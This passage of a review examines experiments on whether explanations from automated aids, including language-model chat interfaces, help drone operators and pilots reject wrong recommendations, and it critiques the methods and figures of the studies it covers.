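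Unlike most of the vehicle experiments, this one included a group that saw recommendations without explanations. People who saw graphs took about 17 seconds to make correct decisions, compared with 14 for that group. Graphs of the full calculation were faster to use than graphs of only the final scores, probably because their symbols made the information easy to check. A researcher who compared only the two kinds of graph would conclude that more explanation saves time, although both groups with graphs may have been slower than the group with no explanation.

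Only people who had graphs were asked to judge whether the information was accurate, and they probably began checking it before they chose a vehicle. Being asked to do this, rather than the graphs themselves, may explain the extra time they took. It may also have contributed, along with the explanation, to the roughly six-point gain in accuracy.

### Higher stakes and a calculator

Operators might check more carefully if mistakes cost them more. Loft and colleagues varied how much money participants could lose by choosing the wrong vehicle. They also provided a calculator for checking the aid's advice, but charged participants to use it. The researchers could count these checks, an advantage over experiments that infer checking from decision times.

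When more money was at stake, participants checked the advice more often and rejected more of the wrong advice. They also reported a higher workload, which Loft and colleagues consider acceptable given the increase in correct rejections. The fuller explanation reduced checking without improving accuracy, and it also eliminated the extra time participants spent on high-stakes missions.

High stakes might encourage participants to check the aid's advice while explanations discourage it, as an invented example shows. Suppose the aid is wrong one time in five, and the calculator costs 10 cents to use and always reveals a mistake. A wrong choice costs 30 cents on a low-stakes mission and $1 on a high-stakes one. Accepting the advice unchecked then loses an average of 6 cents on a low-stakes mission and 20 cents on a high-stakes one, so the calculator is worth using only when the stakes are high.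 But if an explanation persuades the participant that a particular high-stakes recommendation has only a 5% chance of being wrong, the participant expects to lose only 5 cents on average by accepting it, and checking no longer seems worthwhile.

Skipping the check is sensible if the participant's new estimate is correct. Reading an explanation can also be a free way of checking. Loft and colleagues count the drop in calculator use as a benefit because participants also decided faster. But if the recommendation and the explanation both leave out the same storm, the participant becomes more confident for no good reason and skips the one check that would have revealed the mistake.

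The higher correct rejection rate does not by itself show that higher stakes made people better at telling good advice from bad, because people with more to lose may reject more advice of every kind. But they also checked more, which makes real improvement plausible, since a calculation can show which plan is better.

The effect of stakes has also proved hard to repeat. The first experiment in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* used the same method, marking each mission as high or low risk and cutting participants' bonus more for mistakes on the high-risk ones. Stakes had no significant effect on correct rejections, sensitivity or agreement bias. People chose the fuller explanation on 40% of high-risk missions and 37% of low-risk ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. According to the paper, participants probably did take the risk seriously.

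The difference may be due to what participants could do with their extra motivation. A calculator let them test the advice directly, while the explanation showed only the Recommender's own calculation, which they still had to compare with the map. No experiment has compared the two tools at the same stakes.

### Asking operators to check

Confidence labels and the option to open the explanation changed how readily people agreed with the Recommender without improving their sensitivity. Even the standard high-transparency display did more for sensitivity than the confidence labels in the same experiment. The pothole warnings made people rely less on a drone that had become unreliable, which raised their overall performance but did not help them judge its individual reports. Only when higher stakes were combined with a calculator did people both check more and make more correct rejections.

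None of these remedies required people to make the comparison that exposes a mistake. The accuracy question in *Deciphering automation transparency* comes closest, but everyone who saw graphs had to answer it, so its effect on their choices is unknown. When Gegoff and colleagues asked a similar question, people with the fuller display still missed many wrong recommendations, so the question is not a complete solution.

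A more specific question might work better. The software could require operators to mark the hazards on the recommended vehicle's route before choosing, then show them any that were missing from its calculation. In the thunderstorm example, marking the storm would expose the mistake even if the operator had never looked at the graph. To test this, researchers would need to give the same missions and explanations to people with and without the marking step. They would also need to time the step, since an operator with only 12 seconds might not finish it.

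## Explanations written by language models for drone operators

The Recommender's graphs showed its actual calculation, so an operator who compared them with the map could find its mistakes. In some newer systems, a large language model, or a vision-language model that also takes in images, writes the reasons as ordinary text. The operator can ask follow-up questions and get answers in seconds. But the text may not reflect how the software reached its decision, and an incorrect explanation can be just as fluent as a correct one.

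### How a fluent reason can be wrong

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what produced the decision. The reconnaissance robot's messages met this standard, but a language model often has only indirect information about the decision it explains. A classifier makes the decision, a method such as SHAP estimates how far each input pushed the classifier's score up or down, and the language model turns those estimates into prose.

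In an invented example, a detector gives an 80% probability that someone is attacking a drone's network. According to SHAP, a burst of data packets raised the score and a steady battery voltage lowered it. The language model wrongly writes that "the packet burst and the battery voltage point to an attack", which could lead an operator to examine the battery for signs of one.

Such reversals do occur. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) compared generated texts with the SHAP results they were based on. The two smallest models correctly stated whether a factor had raised or lowered the score only 71–76% of the time. When nothing in the data seemed to support an unfavourable decision, the models sometimes invented a reason. One model told employees who had outside job offers that they had few. In a loan example from *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), three of the four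 checkable statements reversed the evidence, although the text gave the right overall verdict. This single example does not show how often such errors happen. More expensive models were more accurate in the first study, but a drone system may use a small model because it answers faster.

An explanation can also mislead by leaving something out. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), which studied explanations of moral judgements by vision-language models, found that people often overlooked flawed reasoning when they agreed with the conclusion. Omissions were the most common flaw and the hardest to detect.

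### A chat window for a drone intrusion detector

In *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, Nguyen (2026) describes an experiment on generated explanations for people who review possible attacks on drones. An attack detector analyses data on the drone's network and physical behaviour using XGBoost, a method that adds up the results of many small decision trees, each built to correct the errors of the earlier ones.

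The 57 participants worked under three conditions: a baseline with no explanations, a dashboard of charts, and a chat interface they could question, which ran on Meta's language model, Llama. The dashboard included SHAP results and plots of how the AI's verdict changes as one input varies. Participants judged each incident before and after seeing the AI's output. They were auditing past incidents, so even a sound result would not show how the chat works during a flight.

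### Changing a right answer to a wrong one

Recording a first judgement lets researchers see who changed their mind, and in which direction. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* restates two measures that Schemmer and colleagues defined in 2023:

- **Relative AI reliance (RAIR).** Of the cases where the person is wrong at first and the AI is right, the share in which the person switches to the right answer.
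- **Relative self-reliance (RSR).** Of the cases where the person is right at first and the AI is wrong, the share in which the person keeps the right answer.

Both measures exclude cases where the person and the AI agree from the start, because such agreement does not clearly show reliance (*Knowing About Knowing*, 2023).

Suppose an auditor judges 20 incidents as attacks or normal flights, and the AI is right about 14. The auditor and the AI agree at first on 11 incidents, nine of them correctly, and the auditor keeps those answers. The other nine decide both measures:

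| | Without explanations | With chat |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor wrong, AI right (5 cases): switches | 2 | 4 |
| Auditor right, AI wrong (4 cases): keeps first answer | 3 | 1 |
| RAIR | 2/5 = 40% | 4/5 = 80% |
| RSR | 3/4 = 75% | 1/4 = 25% |
| Correct final decisions (of 20) | 14 | 14 |
| Correct rejection rate | 3/6 = 50% | 1/6 = 17% |

Accuracy is the same in both columns, but with chat the auditor abandons three correct judgements instead of one. RSR differs from the correct rejection rate because it leaves out the two incidents that both the auditor and the AI got wrong at first.

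### The results match an earlier study of loans

Nguyen reports that participants found the chat more useful than the dashboard and agreed with the AI more, but kept fewer of their correct first judgements and were no more accurate. However, except for two average accuracy scores, every average, standard deviation and test statistic in the table of reliance results is identical to that in a table published earlier in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025). That paper reports an experiment on loan applications, and Nguyen does not cite it.

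Two separate experiments would not produce this match by chance. The test statistics alone show this, because they depend on how all the participants rank against one another. He and colleagues calculated theirs from 306 people in five groups, while the drone study had 57 people under three conditions. Whatever the cause, the matching figures can't count as evidence about drone operators. The finding about usefulness also needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

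The loan experiment is still informative about explanations in a chat. Each participant judged ten applications alone, then saw the AI's verdict and could change their answer. The AI was right on seven. Here too, a control group saw the verdict without explanations. Other groups could explore five kinds of explanation through a dashboard, a chat with scripted questions, or a chat in which GPT-4 chose and worded the explanations. The table leaves out a second scripted chat, which steered people back to their own criteria and gave similar results.

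| | No explanation | Dashboard | Scripted chat | Language-model chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final decisions that matched the AI | 74% | 86% | 89% | 89% |
| Switched after disagreeing | 31% | 57% | 58% | 57% |
| RAIR | 35% | 50% | 60% | 48% |
| RSR | 57% | 29% | 23% | 11% |
| Correct final decisions | 62% | 65% | 67% | 63% |
| Hit rate (calculated) | 76% | 86% | 90% | 87% |
| Correct rejection rate (calculated) | 30% | 15% | 13% | 7% |
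| Average minutes spent | 22 | 34 | 52 | 62 |

The calculated rows follow from the AI's accuracy and the averages for agreement and correct decisions, and could be off by about two points.

People using the language-model chat gave up 89% of the correct first judgements that the AI contradicted, compared with 43% for people without explanations. This share was also significantly higher than in the dashboard group, but not significantly higher than in the scripted-chat group. Despite the extra switching, accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

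Everyone would have done better by accepting every verdict, which would have scored 70%. People in every group could hardly tell good advice from bad, so agreeing more was not a mistake in itself. Per 100 decisions, the language-model group rejected about eight fewer correct verdicts than the control group and accepted about seven more wrong ones. The chat was therefore worse than no explanation if accepting a wrong verdict does even slightly more harm than rejecting a correct one, and missing a real attack on a drone could easily do much more harm.

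### Understanding and trust in the loan experiment

The groups with a dashboard or scripted chat did not differ significantly in how well they felt they understood the AI. He et al. also measured understanding by asking people which three features mattered most and comparing their answers with the SHAP ranking. The language-model group scored significantly lower than the other groups with explanations.

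The language-model group gave up correct judgements most often but did not report the highest trust. People with the dashboard or scripted chats rated the AI as more understandable and predictable than the control group did. The language-model group's ratings fell in between and did not differ significantly from those of the other groups.

He and colleagues suggest that the explanations created an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people thought they understood the AI better than they did. In support, people who felt they understood the features better kept fewer of their correct judgements. But an illusion would not explain why people whose answers were closer to the SHAP ranking also kept fewer. Closeness to that ranking may partly measure how far people had adopted the AI's view of the loan.

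The language-model group asked 1,946 questions, about three per application. The interface suggested around 40% of them, and some people asked the chat whether the applicant was creditworthy. The answer to that question comes from the same source as the first opinion, so it isn't an independent check.

He and colleagues added this group later, instead of randomly assigning people to it alongside the others, so its results are less reliable. Each person also saw only three wrong verdicts. But a newer experiment that included a baseline without explanations also found no benefit for catching mistakes. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged used-car prices with an AI that was right 75% of the time. They overrode 40.0% of the wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with natural-language explanations, although explanations improved overall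 accuracy.

### A drone that explains its way around a chair

*Multimodal AI for UAV* (2025) tested AI-generated explanations with a real drone in a laboratory. When the drone met an obstacle, an app sent its camera image and other data to GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model. The model returned one or two movements, a reason for them and a confidence score, and the operator approved or rejected the plan. Replies took about two seconds on average, but one took more than six.

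The paper reports that users approved 90% of the instructions, but this figure comes only from ten flights past a single chair, in which the drone succeeded 70% of the time. In ten flights among three chairs, the drone succeeded 50% of the time, and the paper gives no approval rate. The "users" were the researchers themselves, who operated the drone in every trial.

The researchers approved nine plans and three flights failed, so at least two approved plans ended in failure. Those plans were not necessarily bad, because some failures came from positioning errors or late detection of the chair. The 90% approval rate is consistent with bad plans causing all three failures or none of them. In the first case, a perfect operator would have approved seven plans, and the researchers caught at most one of the three bad ones. In the second, they rejected a good plan.

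The model's confidence averaged about 83% on both the successful and the failed flights, so it was not useful for predicting failure. The researchers also predicted poorly, giving a 100% chance of success to one plan that failed and 0% to another that reached the target.

They judged eight of the ten explanations to be good. In one of the others, the model recommended moving left while describing both the left and the centre as high risk. A contradiction like this could help an operator by giving them a visible reason to stop. An equally bad plan would be harder to catch if its explanation were consistent.

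Fourteen students, who did not operate the drone, rated the explanations with or without the confidence figure. Ratings of clarity and informativeness did not differ significantly between the two versions, and informativeness was rated slightly higher without the figure. This contradicts the abstract, which describes the explanations as significantly clearer and more informative with the figure.

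### Lower workload in disaster triage

In *A Systems Engineering Framework for Vision-Language-Enabled UAV Triage and Disaster Response*, Saha, Jagadeesha and colleagues (2026) had seven people monitor a simulated drone mission with and without an AI assistant. The assistant interpreted the mission and prompted participants about what to do. Each task lasted about five minutes.

| Average rating (1 to 5) | Without AI | With AI |
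|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 2.29 | 1.43 |
| Effort | 2.43 | 1.43 |
| Frustration | 2.86 | 1.86 |
| Trust in the AI | not asked | 4.64 |

Participants found the work easier with the assistant, but the baseline had no AI, so the advice alone may explain the difference. If everyone worked without the AI first, practice may also have made the second task easier.

Saha and colleagues did not score how participants responded to wrong advice, and the navigation test's approval rate does not separate good plans from bad ones. Neither result can therefore show whether participants relied on the AI appropriately. The evaluation of *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026), a more recent system in which language models plan missions for several drones, involved no human participants.

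### Checking the explanation with another model

Software could check a language model's explanation before an operator relies on it. *Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of check with people who judged a vision-language model's answers about photographs they could not see. An operator who has lost a drone's video link is in a similar position.

The software calculates two scores. Visual fidelity is the share of details in the explanation that a second model confirms in the image. Contrastiveness measures how strongly the explanation supports the chosen answer compared with all the possible answers. Suppose a drone reports a person because it sees a red jacket, an arm and movement, and the second model confirms two of these three details. If the explanation supports "person" with a probability of 0.9 and "log" with 0.6, the combined score is

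(2/3) × 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.40

On one set of questions, showing people this combined score alongside the explanation reduced the share of wrong answers they believed by 15.4 percentage points, compared with showing the explanation alone. They also rejected fewer correct answers. These results exclude "unsure" responses. Every group saw an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether people would have done better without one.

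Participants did about equally well when the same number was labeled "AI confidence", so they probably used it as a general warning. They did as well or slightly better when, instead of the fidelity score, they saw a list of the visual details the second model had confirmed. Such a list would also show a drone operator where to look. But if the second model also mistakes the log for a person, the operator will see a high score beside a false report.

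## Tests with professional operators and real aircraft

Most participants in the experiments so far were students or crowd workers. Professional operators might use explanations differently because they know how aircraft behave and have more practice dividing their attention. There is only indirect evidence on whether explanations also lead professionals to accept more good advice without helping them catch more bad advice. Some studies of professionals vary what the display explains but don't assess operators' decisions to override the aid, while others vary the aid's accuracy but not the explanation.

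### An explanatory panel for Army aviators

Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, tested 24 qualified aviators at the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory, who had flown an average of about 2,600 hours. On a desktop simulator, the aviators did four jobs at once: putting out warning lights, answering radio calls, keeping a moving circle on a target and balancing fuel between tanks. The study did not involve drones. An automated aid could take over any of the jobs, and did so when a computer model estimated that the aviator's workload was too high. It handed jobs back when the estimate fell too low. The researchers set the aid to score 80–85% on each job, so giving it every job was not always wise.

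Each aviator completed four ten-minute sessions. In two, a panel showed the estimated workload and the thresholds at which the aid acted. In the other two, aviators saw only a switch for each job. The researchers also varied who had control. In "voluntary" sessions, the aid suggested a change and the aviator decided whether to accept it, while in "forced" sessions the aid made the change itself.

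| | No panel, forced | No panel, voluntary | Panel, forced | Panel, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Warning-light score | 63.8 | 66.6 | 67.6 | 67.3 |
| Radio score | 47.7 | 61.7 | 40.8 | 76.7 |
| Understanding the situation (0 to 1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Anticipating what comes next (0 to 1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
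| Trust in the aid's performance (1 to 7) | 3.87 | 4.14 | 4.03 | 4.24 |

Vogl and colleagues conclude that the panel raised workload, made multitasking and monitoring worse, and left aviators less able to anticipate events. They recommend hiding such information by default and showing it mainly in training or on request. However, their own averages contradict most of these conclusions. For the workload analysis, they reversed the sign of every score where higher is better, so that a higher number always meant more workload. With the original signs restored, as in the table, average multitasking efficiency rises from 0.63 without the panel to about 0.80 with it, and the warning-light score rises slightly. The panel had a statistically significant effect on only these two workload measures. Self-reported workload was practically the same with and without it.

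The researchers may have read the reversed scores as if they were the originals. That would not explain the result for anticipation, which they did not reverse and which more than doubled with the panel. The only clear support for their recommendation is the lower score for understanding the situation. Unless the published averages are wrong, the study is poor evidence that explanations overload experienced aviators.

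The benefit of voluntary control is more convincing. Aviators did much better on the radio task and understood the situation better when they decided whether to hand over a job. Part of the gain in understanding may be memory, because one question was about which jobs the aid had recently taken over, and people are more likely to remember a handover they made themselves.

Neither the panel nor the type of control significantly changed scores on the trust questionnaire. The evidence that voluntary control increased trust comes mainly from eye movements. Aviators spent less time looking at the fuel task while the aid was running it, which Vogl and colleagues interpret as well-calibrated trust. It could equally be complacency, since the aid was imperfect and the researchers did not count how many of its mistakes the aviators noticed. They also did not score individual suggestions as right or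 wrong, so the study has no correct rejection rate. The panel also let aviators adjust some of the aid's settings, so any effect of the panel could come from the explanation, the extra control, or both.

### Commanding drones from a cockpit

In crewed-uncrewed teaming, people in a helicopter or fighter direct drones while flying their own aircraft. Roth, Schulte and colleagues (2020), in *Transparency for a Workload-Adaptive Cognitive Agent in a Manned–Unmanned Teaming Application*, used the SAT model to design explanations for software that helps a helicopter crew plan and manage missions involving several vehicles. The software adjusts its help to the crew's workload, and the concern was that crews would not understand why it had stepped in. In a human-in-the-loop experiment, explanations improved situation awareness and performance, and participants found the software more human-like.

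This fits the favourable laboratory results and comes from a richer task than choosing between two vehicles. But an overall gain doesn't show that crews became better at stopping bad proposals.

In *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, Scielzo and Lin (2025) put 14 military pilots and 14 people with little or no flying experience in an F-16 simulator, where each commanded four drones through a tablet. The mission was to destroy enemy air defences. The software combined the drones' sensor readings into a confidence score for each of five radar signals. A score above 80% indicated a real target, which the participant should attack, rather than a decoy. The score was sometimes misleading, but participants could check it by opening each drone's readings. After attacking a signal or deciding it was a decoy, they learned whether the target was real.

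Opening those readings is much like opening an explanation, and a wrong score is a specific claim that the participant can reject. But every participant had both the score and the readings, so the experiment can't show whether the readings helped. It mainly tested a trust rating from 1 to 5 that participants updated during the mission. Scielzo and Lin conclude that this rating is a useful indicator of how people respond to recommendations.

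The design also makes the effect of workload hard to isolate. In two of the four missions, some fishing boats turned hostile and the pilot had to steer around them. According to the published schedule, the confidence score was right for seven of the ten signals in those busy missions, but for only two of the ten in the quiet ones. Any difference in results between busy and quiet missions could therefore be due to the accuracy of the score as well as the workload.

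Earlier laboratory research had found that one unreliable drone lowers an operator's trust in the others. An Air Force experiment led by Joseph Lyons tested whether this happens with fighter pilots. *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* (Dolan, 2024) reports that 13 experienced pilots each flew six scenarios in a cockpit simulator, where they monitored four drones, reported errors and chose one drone for a strike. In four of the scenarios, one drone was unreliable. The pilots found that drone more demanding to supervise, but their trust in the reliable ones did not fall significantly.

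A supervisor of several drones needs to trust the good ones more than the bad ones. The result may mean that professionals judge each drone on its own record, while students let one bad experience lower their trust in all of them. But with only 13 pilots, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate drop in trust, and no students flew the same scenarios. Lyons calls for replication and recommends testing theories on people other than students wherever possible.

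### When the quality of the advice changes

In *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments* (Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues, 2023), 28 people used simulated drones to find tornado survivors in Houston and bring them supplies. Only five had worked as a drone pilot or sensor operator. The software recommended flight paths and alternated every three minutes between good paths and poor ones. A poor path might take the drone through smoke or out of the search area. The researchers did not tell participants that the quality would vary.

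Participants could check a suggested path before accepting or rejecting it, or decide without looking. They checked 81% of the 841 sets of recommendations. They rejected 96 sets without looking and accepted only 23 that way. After checking, they accepted nearly three times as many good paths as poor ones. Even those who said they noticed no difference in quality accepted significantly more good paths than poor ones.

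However, when a mission began with poor recommendations, participants rejected more of the good ones that came later. Some of those rejections may have been sensible, because the software did not update a recommended path as the drone moved. If an operator accepted an old recommendation, the drone had to fly back to where it had been when the software made the recommendation.

The path on the map worked somewhat like an explanation because it let people see what was wrong with the advice. A path through a marked smoke zone is much easier to spot than a thunderstorm missing from a bar graph. This may be why people caught so many poor recommendations, although half of the advice was poor, which gave them good reason to keep checking.

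Going from four drones to eight did not significantly change participants' trust or how they responded to recommendations. Participants found fewer survivors with eight drones (83% instead of 91%), but the search area had also nearly doubled while the number of survivors stayed the same. Hartzler and colleagues think the workload was too low to force anyone to skip the checks. They found no significant difference in performance between people with and without drone experience, but a group of five is too small to rule one out.

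*Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Wilson, Long and colleagues, 2021) tested 22 qualified operators of the Army's Gray Eagle or Shadow drones, who had about six years' experience on average. They spent an hour in the Army's training simulator searching a crowded area for an important person. During the search, a new aid alerted them to possible armoured vehicles, and they had to check each alert and confirm or deny it. For half of the operators, 10% of the alerts were false, compared with 30% for the other half.

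The researchers expected operators to trust the more accurate aid much more, but neither trust questionnaire showed a significant overall difference. Answers to two individual questions did differ significantly, as operators with the more accurate aid found it more consistent and were more willing to believe it over themselves when unsure. They therefore seem to have noticed the difference in accuracy without changing their general attitude to the aid much. With 11 people in each group, the study was likely to detect only questionnaire differences larger than about 1.2 standard deviations.

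In a further analysis, tired operators appeared to react more strongly to the aid's accuracy, trusting the better aid more and the worse one less. The analysis divided 22 people into six groups by accuracy and fatigue, so a few individuals could have produced this pattern. If it holds up, it is encouraging, because tired people might be expected to accept whatever the machine proposes. Wilson and colleagues also recorded operators' use of the aid on video, but their published results cover only the ratings, so it is unknown whether operators with the worse aid confirmed more vehicles that were not there.

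### What pilots did in real flights

Simulators can't reproduce how it feels to sit in an aircraft that is about to land itself. In *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025) reviewed about 200 hours of tests with a small two-seat aeroplane between 2021 and 2023. It could taxi, take off, cruise and land by itself, with a safety pilot on board or a remote pilot on the ground. Two test pilots and three engineers later watched recordings of their own flights and estimated, from 0 to 1, how much they had trusted the system at each moment and how much trust they had needed to leave it in control. The pilot took over when the estimated trust was lower than the trust needed.

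Pilots needed the least trust in the system on the ground, more during take-off and the most at landing. In the riskier phases, the pilot's hand hovered over the switch that disengages the autopilot, as a cockpit photograph shows. Just after take-off, any sudden dip of the nose alarmed pilots, even when it was safe. In cruise, trust grew slowly as the system held its course more precisely and flew more smoothly than the pilots could.

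Pilots also intervened for reasons other than software errors. On the ground, they sometimes took over because the software accelerated and braked too gently for their liking. In tests that deliberately rocked the aircraft to measure its stability, they accepted larger movements when they were flying themselves, although they knew that the software could control the movements more finely. Counting every takeover as a caught mistake would greatly overstate how well these pilots judged the system.

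The tests did not compare flights with and without explanations. A message warning that the nose was about to dip might have prevented some alarm, but nobody tested one. Five people who had helped to test the system also reconstructed the trust curves from memory and video, so the curves are more useful for suggesting what to study than as measurements.

### Do student results carry over?

There are some reasons to expect that results from non-professionals also apply to professional operators. Reviews of automation research report complacency among experts as well as beginners. In the DroneResponse study, five of the seven experienced participants, a group that included certified pilots, hobbyists and drone researchers, accepted the false detection of a person. The vehicle-selection task also depends on reading numbers and comparing them with a map, and flying experience does not obviously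 make that easier.

On the other hand, experience could help with errors that look wrong to someone who knows the aircraft. An experienced operator might find a six-minute arrival time implausible in a strong headwind without studying how the software calculated it. Such knowledge would raise the correct rejection rate with or without an explanation, so explanations might add less for professionals than for students, even though the professionals performed better. Alternatively, explanations might help professionals more, because they might see why a listed assumption matters when a student would overlook it.

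Testing both groups on the same missions, with and without explanations, would show which is the case, but studies usually include too few professionals for this. In the vehicle-selection experiment with 131 participants, the estimated change in correct rejections was uncertain by about five percentage points either way. If professionals varied as much, an estimate from 24 of them would be uncertain by about 12 points. An experiment of that size could detect a benefit as large as the 26 points in the first base-defence experiment, but could not distinguish a modest benefit from modest harm.

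### The missing field trial

No trial on real missions has turned up that randomly showed or withheld explanations and counted how many wrong decisions operators overrode. Such a trial would provide the most useful evidence. Van de Merwe and colleagues searched for research on transparency up to January 2021 and allowed for studies in operational settings, but the 17 studies they kept from 1,714 records were all controlled experiments.

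*Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (Smith and Schnell, 2026) reports the closest experiment to a test of real-time explanations in flight. Pilots carried out combat tasks during real aerial manoeuvres while a simulated autonomous agent appeared to control the aircraft. A system that helped them divide their attention between the agent and their other tasks improved performance and trust and reduced workload. The experiment did not test explanations of the agent's decisions.

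The first obstacle to a proper trial is that the aid rarely makes errors. Suppose explanations raise the share of wrong recommendations that operators reject from 70% to 80%, a substantial improvement. Detecting it reliably takes about 290 wrong recommendations with explanations and 290 without. If the aid is wrong 2% of the time, operators would have to make 29,000 decisions to encounter that many. At 20 decisions per mission, that is 1,450 missions, and more if some operators are consistently better than others. Researchers would also have to establish afterwards which recommendations were wrong, which is difficult because nobody flies the routes that operators reject.

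Planting errors would speed up these tests, but safety rules limit what researchers can do in the air. Wang and colleagues planned every test in advance and flew it in simulation first. Researchers cannot let a real aircraft follow a dangerous plan to see whether the operator objects. A safety pilot can prevent an accident, but an operator who knows someone else will step in may check less carefully.

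Recruiting professionals is hard even for simulator work. Wilson and colleagues wanted 34 operators and got 22, partly because of the pandemic. Most arrived after a duty day of more than 12 hours, and none would give up their one free day a week. The researchers also had to build their own aid because restrictions on the simulator's software kept them from using tests that others had already validated. Wang and colleagues could publish only some details of their system because of commercial secrecy. Small studies are difficult to combine into a large one when each team tests a different aid and can't share everything about it.

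A limited trial would still be possible if researchers planted only harmless mistakes, such as sending the slower of two drones to photograph an empty field. Operators could fly real aircraft, and a computer could randomly choose which proposals came with reasons. For the trial to finish in a reasonable time, the aid would have to be wrong much more often than in normal service. That could make the results look better than they would in normal service, because participants using the Recommender's fuller display caught a larger share of its mistakes when it was often wrong.

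## Why explanations raise agreement more than they improve error detection

Operators accept a good deal of bad advice even from aids that give no reasons, so explanations account only for any increase above that baseline.

### Over-trust with no reasons on the screen

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) measured how readily people abandon a judgement when a machine simply disagrees. Participants completed 12 trials of a simulated drone mission. In each trial, they saw eight pictures of possible targets for 0.65 seconds each, four with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian one. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with the participant's answer, and the participant answered again, then chose whether to fire a missile.

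The researchers reminded participants that mistakes could kill children, and the robot told them it could make mistakes. Its answers were random, and it disagreed with participants on half of the trials regardless of the truth. Participants never found out whether they or the robot had been right.

| | Laboratory (135 people) | Online (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| First judgement correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
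| Changed it when the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Changed it when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Reversed the decision to fire or withdraw after disagreement | 61.9% | 66.7% |

Based on the laboratory averages, when the robot disagreed, people gave up about 72% of their wrong judgements and 53% of their correct ones. They had some sense of when they were wrong, but still accepted more than half of the robot's mistaken objections.

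The online averages are less consistent with each other. Someone who changed 67.3% of judgements, regardless of whether those judgements were right, would have scored about 45%. Holbrook and colleagues found that people were more likely to change wrong judgements than correct ones, which should have put the score above 45%, but it was 41.3%. The online reversal rate is therefore safer to use than the loss of accuracy.

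Random advice deserves no weight, so following it was over-trust. But participants were unlikely to discover that the robot was random. A robot that was right 90% of the time would have disagreed with the laboratory participants on about four of the 12 trials, and this one disagreed on six. They also could not check its advice, because the symbol had disappeared. In the laboratory, those who changed their answer had rated their confidence in their first judgement at 49 out of 100, compared with 66 for those who kept theirs. Deferring to a second opinion when unsure is understandable. Holbrook and colleagues also say that the task does not resemble real military targeting.

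Still, people accepted more than half of a machine's wrong objections when it gave no reasons. In the first convoy experiment, participants who saw no reasons accepted about the same share of wrong proposals. Explanations can't be the main source of over-trust if it is this common without them.

### Aids that miss and aids that cry wolf

How much people agree with an aid also depends on the kind of error it tends to make. In *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) had 68 people monitor simulated drones using a collision-avoidance aid. Some versions of the aid tended to miss collisions, while others tended to raise false alarms.

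The researchers separated two kinds of agreement, compliance and reliance. Yamani (2025), in *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust*, a talk on what appears to be the same experiment, illustrates them with a smoke detector. Leaving the building when it sounds is compliance, and staying when it is silent is reliance. Participants complied more with the aid that tended to miss collisions and relied more on the aid that tended to raise false alarms.

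Suppose two drones are on a collision course in 50 out of 100 encounters, and two warning aids are each right 70 times. The first aid misses 30 of the collision courses but never raises a false alarm, so all 20 of its alarms are right, but only 50 of its 80 silences are. The second detects every collision course but also raises 30 false alarms, so all 20 of its silences are right, but only 50 of its 80 alarms are. Although the aids are equally accurate, an operator should trust the first one's alarms and doubt its silences, but trust the second one's silences and doubt its alarms.

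Trust ratings did not reflect this difference. Jackson and colleagues found that trust fell by a similar amount with both kinds of unreliable aid. According to Yamani, the fall in trust statistically accounted for the change in compliance but not the change in reliance. The ratings alone would not show which of the aid's errors the operator was likely to fail to catch.

The result also points to a gap in most explanation displays. They give reasons for a proposal or an alert, but when the aid overlooks a collision, it shows nothing, so the explanations can't help an operator notice the missing alert. If explanations make the aid seem more capable, they might even make operators more likely to assume that no alert means no danger, though nobody appears to have tested this with drones.

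### Three accounts of what explanations add

With the Recommender, explanations helped people accept good advice but did not clearly help them reject bad advice, and the pooled analysis of those experiments found the same. There are three main accounts of why this happens:

- **Competence cue.** Operators take the presence of reasons as a sign that the aid knows what it is doing, whatever the reasons are.
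- **Effort.** Operators read and check the reasons only when they expect the check to be worth the trouble.
- **Verification cost.** Reasons help only when checking the answer with them is easier than working it out without them.

The accounts can all be partly right, but they lead to different predictions:

| | Competence cue | Effort | Verification cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reason with no useful content | More agreement with good and bad advice | Little change | Little change |
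| Higher stakes | Little change | More checking and more bad advice caught | More bad advice caught only if the display allows an easy check |
| An aid that is rarely wrong | More agreement as its reputation grows | Less checking and a larger share of mistakes missed | Little change in how hard a mistake is to find |
| Evidence that contradicts bad advice, shown beside it | Little change | More bad advice caught by people who look | More bad advice caught |

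### Reasons as a sign of competence

In both of Holbrook and colleagues' experiments, people who rated the robot as more intelligent changed their judgement more often when it disagreed with them. Online participants rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.78 out of 5 on average, and their own at 2.85. Both results fit the idea that people defer to apparent competence. However, participants gave these ratings after the mission, so some may have rated the robot highly because they had just followed it 12 times.

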